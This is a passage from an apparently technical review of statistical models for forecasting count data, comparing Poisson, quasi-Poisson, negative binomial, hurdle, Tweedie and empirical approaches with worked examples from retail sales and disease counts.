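X² = Σₜ (yₜ − μ̂ₜ)² / μ̂ₜ

If the counts are Poisson around the fitted means, X² divided by the residual degrees of freedom (the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients) is close to 1. In the example, this ratio would be about 6.4 with a constant mean and about 1 with monthly means. Breheny suggests in lecture notes on regression that it may be better to call the model overdispersed than the data. This series illustrates why, since the same counts are overdispersed around a constant mean but not around monthly means.

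In *Bound on forecasting skill for models of North Atlantic tropical cyclone counts*, Wesley, Mann and colleagues (2024) studied yearly storm counts from 1880 to 2019, which average close to 10. A Poisson regression on three climate measures, including El Niño and Atlantic sea temperature, explains roughly half of the yearly variance. If the other half is Poisson noise with a variance of about 10, the raw variance must be about 20, twice the mean. Around the fitted means, however, the Pearson statistic was consistent with Poisson counts (p = 0.84).

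This does not prove that the storm counts are Poisson. With 140 years of data, the statistic has a standard error of about 12%, so the test would miss a true variance 20% above the mean about half the time. But an excess that small would make little difference to the forecasts, and it is much smaller than the 100% excess in the raw variance.

### Poisson noise as a limit on accuracy

If counts are Poisson, even a perfect forecast of the mean leaves some error. A forecaster who knew that the expected number of storms was 10 would still miss by 2.5 on average. Allowing for the way counts vary between years, Wesley and colleagues estimated the minimum average error at 2.51 storms. Their climate model had an average error of 2.46, with an uncertainty of 0.10, on years left out of the fitting. A more elaborate model, which searched global maps of sea temperature for useful predictors, did no better,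 with an average error of 2.51.

Those models use sea temperatures from August to October, which forecasters do not know before the season starts. With April temperatures instead, the simple model's error was 2.81. Real forecasts made in spring may therefore have some room to improve, although the uncertainty of 0.24 around the 2.81 error makes the gap hard to measure.

Tichy and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Blue Yonder, make a similar argument about shops. If customers act independently and the shop cannot tell which of them will buy, a forecast can hardly be sharper (concentrate its probability more tightly) than a Poisson with the right mean without overstating its certainty. The smallest achievable error, as a percentage of mean sales, then depends on how fast a product sells. Even if the mean is known exactly, the average absolute error is 74% of mean sales for a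 product that sells one unit a day, but only 8% for one that sells 100. They would therefore call an error of 70% excellent for the slow product and an error of 20% disappointing for the fast one.

An artificial set of forecasts for retail sales from the M5 forecasting competition shows how easily managers can go wrong. Each forecast was constructed by working backwards from a sales figure to a mean that could have produced it under a Poisson distribution, so the forecasts were ideal in every department. Yet the average error was 37% of sales in one food department and 77% in one hobby department. Anyone comparing these percentages would have asked for better hobby forecasts, although the whole difference came from how fast the products sold.

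They therefore group forecasts by predicted mean and judge each group separately. They use the ranked probability score, which extends absolute error from a point forecast to a whole predictive distribution, and compare each group's score with the score Poisson outcomes would give. They define the lower grades using negative binomial distributions with larger variances. At a mean of 10, a variance of 10 is perfect, 18 is excellent, 26 is good, 48 is fair and 136 is unacceptable. For other means, they make the excess variance proportional to μ^1.5, between the linear and quadratic rules. This rule fits their data well, but they would like a better theoretical explanation for it.

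The Poisson ideal scores 100% on this scale. On the M5 data, a tree-based machine-learning model scored 66%, and a simple average of sales on the same weekday over the last four weeks scored 57%. Blue Yonder's next-day forecasts for Sainsbury's in October 2023 scored 85%, across more than 250 million combinations of product, shop and day.

Tichy and colleagues describe the noise in the Sainsbury's forecasts as only slightly above Poisson, which seems to understate it. The grades appear to be evenly spaced, which puts 85% close to the excellent benchmark, whose variance at a mean of 10 is 18, compared with 10 for a Poisson. The researchers also removed cases in which a product with predicted sales of 20 or more sold nothing. Those were probably stock shortages, but they included some of the largest misses. Blue Yonder, which has applied for patents on the rating method, forecasts a variance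 as well as a mean in its own product. The Poisson can therefore be a useful yardstick for retail forecasts even if it isn't the best distribution to publish.

Counts can vary less than a Poisson model assumes. *Stochastic Predictive Analytics for Stocks in the Newsvendor Problem* (2025) reports an average ranked probability score of 5.3 with Poisson demand and 4.8 with a model that combined binomial, Poisson and negative binomial demand (lower is better). Binomial demand scored best for series whose past variance was below their mean, which suggests that the Poisson distribution was too wide for them.

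### Quasi-Poisson

If the errors are still too large after a careful attempt at the mean equation, a supporter of the Poisson can keep the estimating equation and relax the variance:

Var(Yₜ) = φμₜ

The quasi-Poisson model estimates the dispersion φ as the Pearson statistic divided by the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. (tscount uses φ for a different quantity.) The coefficients are the same as in an ordinary Poisson fit, and only the inference changes, according to the documentation of the R package collection topmodels. The standard errors are multiplied by √φ. In an example from Rodríguez's lecture notes, φ is 1.829, so they rise by 35%.

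Rodríguez warns that this correction treats all lack of fit as noise. Suppose an analyst fits the seasonal Poisson series above with one mean per quarter instead of one per month. The estimate of φ would be about 2, although the counts have no excess variance around their true means. The forecast would be 14 for each of April, May and June, whose true means are 8, 14 and 20. Doubling the variance makes the uncertainty look more realistic but leaves April's forecast too high and June's too low.

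The assumption that φ is the same at every mean also matters. Ver Hoef and Boveng (2007), in *Quasi-Poisson vs. Negative Binomial Regression*, compared the two models on aerial counts of harbour seals at 423 sites in Alaska. They estimated φ = 25.9 for the quasi-Poisson and α = 0.77 for the negative binomial. With those values, a site with an expected 100 seals has ten times the weight of a site with 10 in the quasi-Poisson fit, but only 1.1 times the weight in the negative binomial fit. The different weights changed the estimated effect of date. The expected count on 18 August was 1.17 times that on the average survey date in the quasi-Poisson fit, and 2.45 times in the negative binomial fit.

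The quasi-Poisson variance matched the squared errors much better at large sites, and the negative binomial variance matched them slightly better at small ones. With enough data and a correct mean equation, both fits should approach the same coefficients, so a gap this wide is a reason to check whether the date effect is the same at every site.

The quasi-Poisson's greatest weakness for forecasting is that it specifies a mean and a variance but no distribution. Ver Hoef and Boveng note that forecasters therefore cannot use likelihood-based criteria such as AIC to choose between it and a negative binomial. Forecasters also have to choose a distribution before they can calculate a quantile or the probability of a month without sales, and the result depends on which one they choose. Suppose a product has mean monthly sales of 2 and φ = 2, so the variance is 4. If sales are negative binomial,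 the probability of selling nothing in a month is 25%. If customers always buy in pairs and the number of pairs is Poisson with mean 1, the mean and variance are the same, but the probability is 37%.

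## The case for the negative binomial model

The negative binomial allows extra variance, as the quasi-Poisson does, but it also specifies a complete distribution. A rate that varies for unmeasured reasons can produce exactly this distribution, and so can events that arrive in batches.

### A rate that varies

Suppose the mean equation gives μ for next month, but the actual rate will be μZ, where Z stands for everything the equation leaves out, such as the weather or a local outbreak. Let Z have a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance α, and write k for 1/α. If the count is Poisson once Z is known, its overall probability is the Poisson probability averaged over all possible values of Z:

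P(Y = y) = ∫ [e^(−μz) (μz)ʸ / y!] × [kᵏ z^(k−1) e^(−kz) / Γ(k)] dz

The terms in z combine to z^(y+k−1) e^(−(k+μ)z), whose integral from zero to infinity is Γ(y + k) / (k + μ)^(y+k). Substituting this integral gives the negative binomial formula stated earlier, with size k.

As in the seasonal Poisson series, variation in the rate adds to the Poisson variance. Here the rate is μZ, and its variance, αμ², is the amount added. This makes α easier to interpret, because √α is the standard deviation of the rate as a share of its mean. With an α of 0.2, the rate typically differs from its mean by about 45%, and with an α of 0.01, by about 10%.

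*Time-Varying Dispersion Integer-Valued GARCH Models* (Barreto-Souza, Piancastelli and colleagues, 2022) points out that any Z with mean 1 and variance α gives the same variance, μ + αμ². Only a gamma-distributed Z gives the negative binomial. The gamma is attractive mainly because the integral has a closed form, which is not evidence that real rates follow a gamma distribution. A different distribution for Z could produce a heavier or lighter tail with the same mean and variance.

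Medical statisticians often use the gamma argument to explain differences between people. *Trial design considerations in the face of overdispersion and time-varying event rates* (2026), on asthma trials, assumes that patients have similar but not identical event rates, so that counts across patients are negative binomial. This argument does not carry over directly to a time series. If a clinic follows the same 100 patients and each has a constant rate, the monthly total is a sum of independent Poisson counts, which is itself Poisson, however much the patients differ. For the total to be overdispersed, the rates have to move together from month to month in a way the mean equation does not capture, as they would in a bad flu season that affects all the patients.

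### Customers who buy several units

The second derivation has a constant rate but lets events come in batches. Suppose the number of customers who buy a product in a day is Poisson with mean λ, and each buys j units with probability

P(X = j) = θʲ / (−j ln(1 − θ)), for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on

This is the logarithmic distribution. Its parameter θ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger θ means larger purchases.

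The simplest way to find the distribution of total sales is to use the probability generating function, E[sʸ], which identifies a distribution over whole numbers uniquely. For one purchase it is ln(1 − θs) / ln(1 − θ). For a Poisson number of independent purchases, we subtract 1 from this, multiply by λ and take the exponential, which gives

E[sʸ] = ((1 − θ) / (1 − θs))ᵏ, with k = −λ / ln(1 − θ)

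This is the generating function of a negative binomial with size k and mean kθ / (1 − θ). Snyder and colleagues credit the result to Quenouille (1949) and use it to justify modelling demand for slow-moving goods as negative binomial.

The Sainsbury's purchases described earlier offer a rough check on the logarithmic assumption. Under a logarithmic distribution, the share of items that customers buy in batches of j is (1 − θ)θ^(j−1). Setting θ to 0.125 matches the 87.5% of items that customers bought singly. The formula then predicts 10.9% in pairs and 1.4% in threes, compared with actual figures of 9.8% and 1.5%. It predicts only 0.2% in batches of four or more, compared with about 1.2% in the data. The logarithmic distribution therefore describes ordinary shopping well but underestimates the share of large purchases, which matter most for the upper tail.

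### Linear or quadratic variance

The two mechanisms lead to different variances when the mean changes. If a busy season brings more customers who each buy as much as before, λ rises and θ stays the same, so the variance remains 1 / (1 − θ) times the mean. If instead the rate is uncertain by a fixed percentage, α stays the same and the variance is μ + αμ².

The NB1 version of the negative binomial model has a variance proportional to the mean, φμ, as in the quasi-Poisson model. Its size parameter is μ / (φ − 1), which grows with the mean. The NB2 version has variance μ + αμ².

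The table compares NB1 and NB2 for a product with average sales of 10 in a typical month, 2 in the quietest month and 40 at the seasonal peak. Setting φ = 3 for NB1 and α = 0.2 for NB2 gives both a variance of 30 at a mean of 10.

| Mean | NB1 variance | NB1 95% interval | NB2 variance | NB2 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 to 9 | 2.8 | 0 to 6 |
| 10 | 30 | 2 to 23 | 30 | 2 to 23 |
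| 40 | 120 | 21 to 64 | 360 | 11 to 84 |

A forecaster with data only from typical months could not distinguish NB1 from NB2. At the peak, however, the NB2 interval is 1.7 times as wide as the NB1 interval. If NB2 is right and the forecaster uses NB1, sales will exceed the NB1 upper limit of 64 in more than one peak month in ten, instead of one in forty.

Real data often fall between NB1 and NB2. In *A spatiotemporal negative binomial model with dynamic dispersion*, Silva, Piancastelli and Barreto-Souza (2026) report monthly tuberculosis cases in the state of São Paulo from 2001 to 2024. Dracena, a rural area, averaged 7.3 cases a month, with a variance 3.65 times the mean. The area around São Paulo city averaged 699, with a variance 11.6 times the mean. An NB2 model with α fitted to Dracena would imply a ratio of about 256 for the city, while NB1 would imply 3.65, which is far closer to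 the observed ratio. However, these raw variances include trends and seasons, and the comparison is between places, not months. Outbreaks in a large city's many districts partly cancel out, whereas a seasonal peak in one place may affect everyone there at once.

*A Semiparametric Bayesian Generalized Linear Mixed Model with a Nonparametric Count Distribution* (2026) avoids the first problem by estimating the variance of daily seizure counts around a modelled mean, and it lets the data determine the shape of the distribution. The estimated ratio of variance to mean rose to about 9 at means between 10 and 20 and then levelled off. In the NB2 model the ratio kept rising, to more than twice that level at the highest means. NB2 therefore gave too much probability to extreme counts on bad days and too little to the moderately high counts that were most common then. It even understated the chance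 of 20 or more seizures. On good days it predicted too few zeros.

NB2 has an advantage in estimating the mean. For a fixed α, the slope of its log-likelihood with respect to μ is

(y − μ) / (μ + αμ²)

With the size parameter held fixed, the slope of the NB2 log-likelihood with respect to the mean is the forecast error divided by the variance, which averages zero at the true mean whatever the distribution of the counts. NB2 therefore shares the Poisson model's protection against a wrong distribution. In NB1 the size changes with the mean, which adds terms to the slope that may not average to zero if the counts are not really NB1. A forecaster who prefers NB1's linear variance can avoid this problem by estimating the mean with Poisson quasi-likelihood and adding the NB1 distribution afterwards.

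### The same mean and median, but 34 times the tail

*Assessing predictive count data distributions* (Kolassa, 2016) gives an example of two forecasts with the same mean but different probabilities of large values. One is a Poisson distribution with mean 0.4, which might describe daily sales of a slow-selling product in one shop. The other is a negative binomial distribution with the same mean and a size of 0.2, so α is 5 and the variance is 1.2, three times the mean.

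| | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of 0 | 67% | 80% |
| Probability of 1 | 27% | 11% |
| Probability of more than 3 | 0.00078 | 0.026 |
| 95% quantile | 2 | 2 |
| 99% quantile | 2 | 5 |

A forecaster judged on squared error would report 0.4 under either model, and one judged on absolute error would report 0, so neither measure could distinguish the two forecasts. But selling more than three units in a day is 34 times as likely under the negative binomial as under the Poisson. The negative binomial implies about ten such days a year, while the Poisson implies one every three and a half years.

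The negative binomial also predicts more days without sales. With the mean fixed, a higher probability of large counts requires a higher probability of zero, and the probability of selling exactly one unit falls by more than half. The two distributions have the same 95% quantile and differ only at higher quantiles, so a shop that stocks to the 95% level would make the same decision with either.

Kolassa also tested both distributions on daily sales from two European retailers, with 1,000 series from each and forecasts up to 100 days ahead. The regressions included the day of the week, price, trend and Christmas. Poisson regression did badly because it did not allow for the overdispersion. Negative binomial regression did much better, but only about as well as using the past distribution of sales on the same weekday. All these methods gave too little probability to high sales.

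### Updating a gamma distribution after each count

The gamma derivation also leads to a way of forecasting a rate that drifts over time. In the method of Harvey and Fernandes, which Snyder and colleagues set out, the forecaster describes what is known about the current rate by a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. Its mean is a/b and its variance a/b². When a count y arrives, Bayes' rule changes a to a + y and b to b + 1. The forecaster then multiplies both by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1:

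aₜ₊₁ = δ(aₜ + yₜ)

bₜ₊₁ = δ(bₜ + 1)

The discount leaves the mean a/b unchanged but divides the variance by δ, because the rate may have changed since the last count. The forecast for the next count is a Poisson distribution averaged over this gamma distribution, so it is negative binomial, with mean a/b and variance (a/b)(1 + 1/b).

With δ = 0.9, b settles at 9. If a is then 18, the expected count is 2. After a count of 5, a becomes 0.9 × 23 = 20.7 and the expected count rises to 2.3, exactly as in exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.1. Forecasts have a wider spread relative to their mean at the start of a series. If a and b both start at zero, b is only 0.9 after the first count, and the variance of the next forecast is 2.1 times its mean. Over a long series this ratio falls to 1/δ, or 1.11.

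The model is unsuitable for many products because δ sets both the spread of the forecast and the speed of learning. Suppose sales come in bursts around a steady average, with a variance three times the mean. Matching that ratio requires a δ of 1/3, which puts a weight of two thirds on the latest count, so the forecast would jump after every burst. A δ suited to the steady average would give nearly Poisson intervals, which are too narrow for these sales.

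Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026), in *fable.intermittent*, found evidence of this problem when they compared eleven methods on four sets of series with many zeros. On daily sales of 118 pasta products, the gamma-Poisson method came last on five of six measures and second to last on the other. They attribute its poor results at high quantiles to the low variance of the fitted gamma distribution, which makes the model behave much like a Poisson. Their version of the update may also contribute. As they write it, the discount applies to the old a and b but not to the newest count, so the long-run ratio of variance to mean is 2 − δ, which can never exceed 2.

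Harvey and Fernandes also proposed a model that uses a negative binomial distribution with a constant size parameter and updates a beta distribution for the probability parameter. The size parameter gives the model a second source of spread. In the comparison by Damato and colleagues, this model did much better than the gamma-Poisson method on most measures.

### Smoothing with a separate dispersion parameter

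Negative binomial exponential smoothing controls the spread of its forecasts separately from how quickly it learns from new observations. It updates the mean with the smoothing equation described earlier, either plain or damped, and estimates another parameter for the ratio of variance to mean. In the version Damato and colleagues tested, this ratio is constant, so the model is NB1. Forecasts more than one step ahead come from simulation, as they do for INGARCH models.

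On the pasta data, negative binomial smoothing had the smallest squared error of the eleven methods compared. Its loss at the 97.5% quantile was 0.135, compared with 0.207 for the gamma-Poisson method (lower is better). Across the four datasets, it was almost always among the five best methods. In the car-parts comparison by Snyder and colleagues, distributions more flexible than the Poisson also did better. These results support negative binomial smoothing as a default for intermittent demand (demand with many zero periods), although a distribution that stayed fixed over time was often just as good on short or very sparse series.

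Other models are better suited than smoothing to some series, such as those whose level changes suddenly. *dsp* (2026), a guide to an R package, describes a negative binomial model that helps with these changes because the log of its mean follows a trend that can bend sharply. Its size parameter can grow without limit, so the model can approach a Poisson if the data are not overdispersed.

In *Count Time Series Modeling with Gaussian Copulas* (2020), Jia, Kechagias and colleagues build a negative binomial series from a Gaussian one. They start with a correlated Gaussian series, convert each value to its cumulative probability, and take the negative binomial quantile at that probability. A Gaussian value of 1, for example, has a cumulative probability of 84% and becomes the 84% quantile of the count distribution. Negative correlation in the Gaussian series becomes negative correlation in the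 counts, which simple INAR models cannot produce. They apply the method to weekly sales of a soft drink, which were overdispersed and negatively correlated from one week to the next. In this model, the counts follow a negative binomial distribution over the long run, but the one-step forecast given past counts generally does not.

### Neural networks that output μ and α

Dispersion is hard to estimate precisely from a short series. In the earlier example of 24 Poisson counts, the standard error for α is about 0.15 at a mean of 2, and reducing it to 0.02 would take more than a century of monthly data. Estimates from long series can also be quite imprecise. Barreto-Souza and colleagues had 646 weeks of measles cases from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, and the 95% confidence interval for the size parameter ran from 0.52 to 0.95, which corresponds to an α between about 1.1 and 1.9.

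Retailers can get around this problem by learning from thousands of series at once. *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) introduced an early and influential method of this kind, developed at Amazon. DeepAR is a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from one period to the next. In each period it takes in the latest count, its previous summary and predictors such as price, and it outputs μ and α for a negative binomial distribution of the next count, with variance μ + αμ². The function log(1 + eˣ) keeps both parameters positive. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximise the likelihood across all series. To forecast later periods, the program again simulates counts, feeding each one back into the network as if it had occurred. Salinas and colleagues reported accuracy about 15% better than the leading methods of the time.

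Networks learn poorly from inputs of very different sizes, such as the sales of a product that sells one unit a week and one that sells thousands. DeepAR therefore divides the inputs by a scale factor ν, which is one plus the product's average sales, then multiplies the output for μ by ν and divides the output for α by √ν. It doesn't rescale the sales being modeled, because that would turn whole numbers into fractions, for which the negative binomial has no probabilities. For a given network output, the excess variance αμ² then grows as ν^1.5. This power is between those of NB1 and NB2, and Tichy and colleagues found that the same power fit their retail data. The network can still learn to depart from this rule.

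Researchers still use negative binomial outputs, but often with other networks. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues tested several networks on more than 40,000 retail and supply chain series in *Intermittent time series forecasting* (2026). They recommend TiDE, a simpler network that takes in a window of past values and outputs the distributions for all future periods at once. With negative binomial outputs, TiDE had a lower average loss than DeepAR on three of five datasets, about the same loss on one, and a higher loss on the dataset with the shortest series. They also tried two alternatives to the negative binomial and found no major difference except at the 99% quantile, where one of the alternatives did better.

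*Switch-Hurdle* (2026) separates the question of whether a product sells from the question of how much. Its network outputs the probability p of any sale, along with μ and α for a negative binomial from which the zeros have been removed:

P(Y = 0) = 1 − p

P(Y = y) = p × NB(y) / (1 − NB(0)), for y = 1, 2, 3 and so on

NB(y) is the ordinary negative binomial probability. This model allows frequent zeros without requiring a long tail, whereas in Kolassa's example the frequent zeros came with one.

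In *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts*, Huang (2026) forecast disease cases using a network that outputs the logarithms of the mean and the size parameter. Its inputs include recent cases in the same place, cases in neighbouring places, and the season. On weekly cases of four diseases in Japan's 47 prefectures, its average interval score was 0.6% to 1.0% better than that of a group of three transformer networks, although the difference was statistically clear for only one disease. It clearly beat DeepAR. It was sometimes better than ordinary negative binomial regression and sometimes about equal, so much of the benefit may come from the distribution and well-chosen predictors, not the network. Huang also derives a limit on how far the coverage of such forecasts can fall from that of the true model.

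### Letting the dispersion change

DeepAR outputs a new α every period, but most statistical models estimate one α for the whole series. *glmSTARMA* (2026), which introduces an R package for counts in several places, notes that most existing models describe only the mean and so implicitly assume constant dispersion. The package adds a second equation for the dispersion, based on how far recent counts were from their expected values.

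Barreto-Souza and colleagues give the size parameter an equation of its own, much like the INGARCH equation for the mean. If kₜ is the size in week t, their estimate for the measles series is

kₜ = 0.775 + 0.079 yₜ₋₁

They also let the size depend on its previous value, but the estimated weight on that value was zero. After a week without cases the size is 0.775, close to the 0.736 they estimated for a model with constant size. After a week with 50 cases it is 4.7. If the expected count is then 45, the standard deviation is about 22, compared with 53 under the constant size. The model with a changing size fitted much better, with an AIC of 2,671 instead of 2,797, and it had smaller errors in 446 one-week forecasts. Too many outcomes fell near the middle of the constant-size model's predictive distributions, which suggests that these were too wide.

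Some of this improvement may come from correcting the variance formula. Because the size grows with the level of the series, the ratio of variance to mean levels off during large outbreaks, as it did in the seizure data. An NB1 model, which keeps this ratio constant, might have captured much of the same effect with fewer parameters, but Barreto-Souza and colleagues compared their model only with the constant-size version. The extra parameters are also hard to estimate. In simulations with 500 observations, estimates of the constant in the size equation had a standard deviation of 0.58, larger than its true value of 0.5.

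Silva and colleagues extended the method to tuberculosis in 61 areas of São Paulo state. In their model, the mean and the size parameter for each area also depend on recent cases nearby. In the four areas they show, the 95% intervals contained close to 95% of the observed counts, while Poisson intervals were far too narrow. They attribute the improvement to letting dispersion change over time, but their comparison does not isolate that effect. They did not fit a negative binomial model with a constant size for each area, which could have corrected much of the problem with the Poisson intervals. The other model they compared, glmSTARMA, did have changing dispersion, but it used the same coefficients for every area, and its intervals contained only 77% of the counts for São Paulo city. Separate coefficients for each area may therefore have mattered as much as changing dispersion.

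### Less variance than the Poisson, and more than one peak

The negative binomial variance cannot be smaller than the mean, whatever the value of α. Suppose a clinic has ten appointments a day, and each patient attends with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Attendance has a mean of 9 and a variance of 0.9. The smallest variance a negative binomial model with that mean can approach is 9, in the Poisson limit. The Poisson model assigns a 29% probability to more than ten patients attending, which is impossible with ten appointments.

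The negative binomial distribution also has only one peak. Damato and colleagues note that intermittent demand sometimes has two, one at zero and another at the most common order size. Consider a product sold only in boxes of six, with one box sold on half of all days and none on the others. Daily sales have a mean of 3 and a variance of 9. A negative binomial with that mean and variance gives a 19% probability to zero and 5% to six, when both should be 50%. The remaining 76% goes to numbers that never occur. Estimating the probability of zero separately, as Switch-Hurdle does, would correct the probability of zero, but the model would still spread the other 50% over many order sizes when only six is possible.

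## The case for other distributions, or none

Some series fit none of the three distributions. An example is a product that sells on 30% of days and, on those days, sells one unit plus a Poisson number with mean 4. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested forecasting methods on simulated demand of this kind. Sales average 1.5 units a day with a variance of 6.45. A negative binomial with that mean and variance gives a 52% probability of a day without sales, when the true probability is 70%. Forecasters can instead choose a more flexible distribution, or work from past values and past errors without choosing a distribution.

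### Modelling the zeros separately

A hurdle-shifted model separates the chance of any demand from its size:

Y = O × (1 + Z)

O is 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise, and Z is an ordinary count, usually Poisson or negative binomial. Adding 1 to Z makes demand positive whenever O is 1. The product above follows a hurdle-shifted Poisson with π = 0.3 and a mean of 4 for Z. Switch-Hurdle, described earlier, instead removes zero from a negative binomial and rescales the other probabilities.

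A zero-inflated model has two sources of zeros. With probability w the count has to be zero, and otherwise it comes from an ordinary count distribution, which can also produce a zero:

P(Y = 0) = w + (1 − w) P(Z = 0)

P(Y = y) = (1 − w) P(Z = y), for y = 1, 2, 3 and so on

Suppose a shop has a product in stock on half of all days, and sales on those days are Poisson with mean 1. Under this zero-inflated model, sales are zero on 68% of days: 50% because there is no stock and 18% because nobody buys. A hurdle model with 68% zeros, and the same Poisson with zero removed for the other days, gives identical probabilities, so nobody can tell from sales figures alone which model is right. The choice matters if the shop knows it will have stock tomorrow, because the probability of no sales in the zero-inflated model then falls to 37%.

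Hurdle models can also handle too few zeros. Zero inflation can only raise the 37% share of zeros in a Poisson with mean 1, while a hurdle model can lower it. In *A comparison of zero-inflated and hurdle models for modeling zero-inflated count data*, Feng (2021) simulated samples of 300 to 700 independent observations from both models. The hurdle model fitted better when some observations had fewer zeros than the count distribution implied. The zero-inflated model fitted better when its two kinds of zero had very different probabilities. Otherwise the fits were almost the same, so a forecaster with five years of monthly data, or 60 observations, is unlikely to be able to tell the models apart by their fit.

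### The Tweedie distribution

The Tweedie family covers zeros and positive demand with a single distribution. For a power ρ between 1 and 2, a Tweedie variable is the sum of a Poisson number of gamma amounts, as if a Poisson number of customers each bought a gamma-distributed quantity. (The negative binomial has a similar derivation, with logarithmic batches in place of gamma amounts.) If the mean is μ and the dispersion is φ, then

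Var(Y) = φμ^ρ

P(Y = 0) = exp(−μ^(2−ρ) / (φ(2 − ρ)))

The closer ρ is to 1, the more alike the gamma amounts are, so the distribution can have one peak at zero and another near the usual order size. Its positive values are continuous, so a forecaster has to round them to get counts. But the forecaster can divide sales by a typical order size before fitting, which a negative binomial does not allow.

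The density contains an infinite sum. Many programs avoid it with a shortcut called the Tweedie loss, which drops the sum and fixes φ at 1. In *Intermittent time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood*, Damato, Azzimonti and Corani (2025) found that it shortens the upper tail. On online retail sales, their model's loss at the 99% quantile was 3.39 with the shortcut and 2.98 with the full density (lower is better). The shortcut may still be adequate for forecasting the mean.

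### TWEES

In September 2026 Damato and colleagues added a Tweedie smoothing model, TWEES, to their fable.intermittent package. It has one equation for the mean and another for the probability of any demand:

μₜ = (1 − a − b) m + a yₜ₋₁ + b μₜ₋₁

πₜ = (1 − c − d) p + c oₜ₋₁ + d πₜ₋₁

Here m is the average of the past counts, p is the share of past periods with demand, and oₜ₋₁ is 1 if there was demand in the last period and 0 if there was not. Both equations are damped exponential smoothing. The model then sets the Tweedie probability of zero equal to 1 − πₜ and solves for the dispersion:

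φₜ = μₜ^(2−ρ) / ((2 − ρ) × (−log(1 − πₜ)))

Suppose the current mean is 1.5, the probability of demand is 30%, ρ is 1.2, and both smoothing equations put a weight of 0.1 on the latest period, with no damping. Selling six units raises the mean to 1.95 and the probability of demand to 37%. Selling one unit also raises the probability to 37%, but lowers the mean to 1.45. The variance of the next forecast is 10.3 after the large sale and 5.7 after the small one. A model with a single smoothing equation could not treat a small sale as a sign of more frequent but smaller orders. In preliminary tests, a version of TWEES with only the equation for the mean did worse.

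Matching the mean and the probability of zero leaves only ρ to control the variance. Substituting φₜ into the variance formula gives μₜ² / ((2 − ρ) × (−log(1 − πₜ))), which rises with ρ. TWEES restricts ρ to between 1.2 and 1.8. Its variance for the simulated product at the start of this section would therefore be at least 7.9, while the true variance is 6.45. A hurdle-shifted Poisson would fit that product exactly. Order sizes vary more in real demand, and there TWEES was usually among the best methods in the package's comparison on four datasets.

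### Counts that vary less than a Poisson

None of these models is designed for the clinic with ten appointments, where attendance has a mean of 9 and a variance of only 0.9. The Conway-Maxwell-Poisson distribution adds a parameter ν to the Poisson formula:

P(Y = y) is proportional to λʸ / (y!)^ν

With ν = 1, the Conway-Maxwell-Poisson is the Poisson. A larger ν makes the probabilities fall faster on both sides of the peak, so the variance drops below the mean, and a smaller ν has the opposite effect. Matching the clinic's mean and variance requires a ν of about 10.5. The probability of more than ten patients is then 5%, compared with 29% for the Poisson. The true probability is zero, so a binomial is better when the forecaster knows the upper limit. The Conway-Maxwell-Poisson is more useful for regular counts without a known limit. It is awkward to fit because λ is not the mean and the constant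 that makes the probabilities add up to 1 has no simple formula.

### What extra parameters cost

Defenders of the negative binomial can reply that a short series does not contain enough information for all this flexibility. TWEES estimates seven parameters for each series, while negative binomial smoothing estimates four. In the Royal Air Force spare-parts data that Damato and colleagues use, 90% of months have no demand, so a series of 84 months has about eight positive counts. A hurdle model must estimate the whole distribution of order sizes from those eight counts. The zeros can be difficult to model too. *Evaluating statistical models for overdispersed multiomics data*, a 2026 study of tissue images, found the zero part of a zero-inflated negative binomial so unstable that it based its conclusions on the count part.

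One compromise is to use the data to select the distribution. The fable.intermittent package has a method that fits five distributions, from the Poisson to the Tweedie, and keeps the one with the lowest BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters. An extra parameter lowers the BIC only if it multiplies the likelihood by more than the square root of the number of observations. That is a factor of about 5 for two years of monthly data and about 43 for five years of daily data. Short series often have too little data to meet even the lower threshold, so they tend to end up with simple distributions.

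The results for single series support this caution. Damato and colleagues compared Tweedie and negative binomial distributions in their Gaussian process models, which let the mean vary smoothly over time. On automotive series with 18 months of history, the negative binomial had the lower loss at the 99% quantile, 2.45 against 2.56. On the online retail series, with 333 days of history, the Tweedie had the lower loss, 2.98 against 3.22.

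A network trained on many series at once has much more data for estimating its extra parameters. In the comparison of local and global models described earlier, Damato and colleagues tried two alternatives to TiDE's negative binomial output, the hurdle-shifted negative binomial and the Tweedie. The choice mattered mainly at the 99% quantile, where the Tweedie reduced the average loss on all five datasets, by between 0.13 and 0.97. The Tweedie is therefore worth the extra effort mainly for forecasters who need the far upper tail and have long histories or many related series.

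### Past values as the forecast

The simplest forecast without a distributional family is the empirical distribution, which gives each past value equal weight. If 14 of the last 20 months had no demand, the forecast probability of zero next month is 70%. Quantiles come from sorting the past values. The method allows any number of peaks and any share of zeros, but it assumes that future counts are independent draws from the same distribution as past ones. A trend or seasonal pattern violates this assumption. Using only values from the same month of the year handles a stable seasonal pattern, but five years of data then provide only five values for forecasting a December.

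When demand is very sparse, a model may have little to learn beyond the empirical distribution. On the Royal Air Force parts, the empirical distribution beat the two best neural networks in the comparison of local and global models, both on squared error and at the 80% and 90% quantiles. On the simulated product, Ebrahim and colleagues found that the empirical deciles (the 10%, 20%, ..., 90% quantiles) did better than a fitted negative binomial. That simulation favoured the empirical distribution, because sales were independent from day to day and their distribution had two peaks, which a negative binomial cannot reproduce.

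An empirical distribution gives zero probability to any count above the largest one observed. If the past n counts and the next one are equally likely to come in any order, the next one exceeds the past maximum with probability at most 1/(n + 1). With 18 months of history, that is up to 5.3%, so the next count could exceed an empirical "99% quantile" about five times as often as it should. The maximum becomes a safe 99% limit only after 99 observations, which is more than eight years of monthly data. On the 18-month automotive series, the empirical distribution had a loss of 4.32 at the 99% quantile, far worse than either Gaussian process model.

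Bootstrap methods simulate possible futures by resampling past data. The WSS method of Willemain, Smart and Schwarz (2004) estimates the probability of demand after a period with demand and after a period without it. It uses these two probabilities to simulate which future periods have demand. For each of those periods, it draws a past order size, adds random noise and rounds the result. The forecaster repeats the simulation many times and takes the quantiles of the simulated counts.

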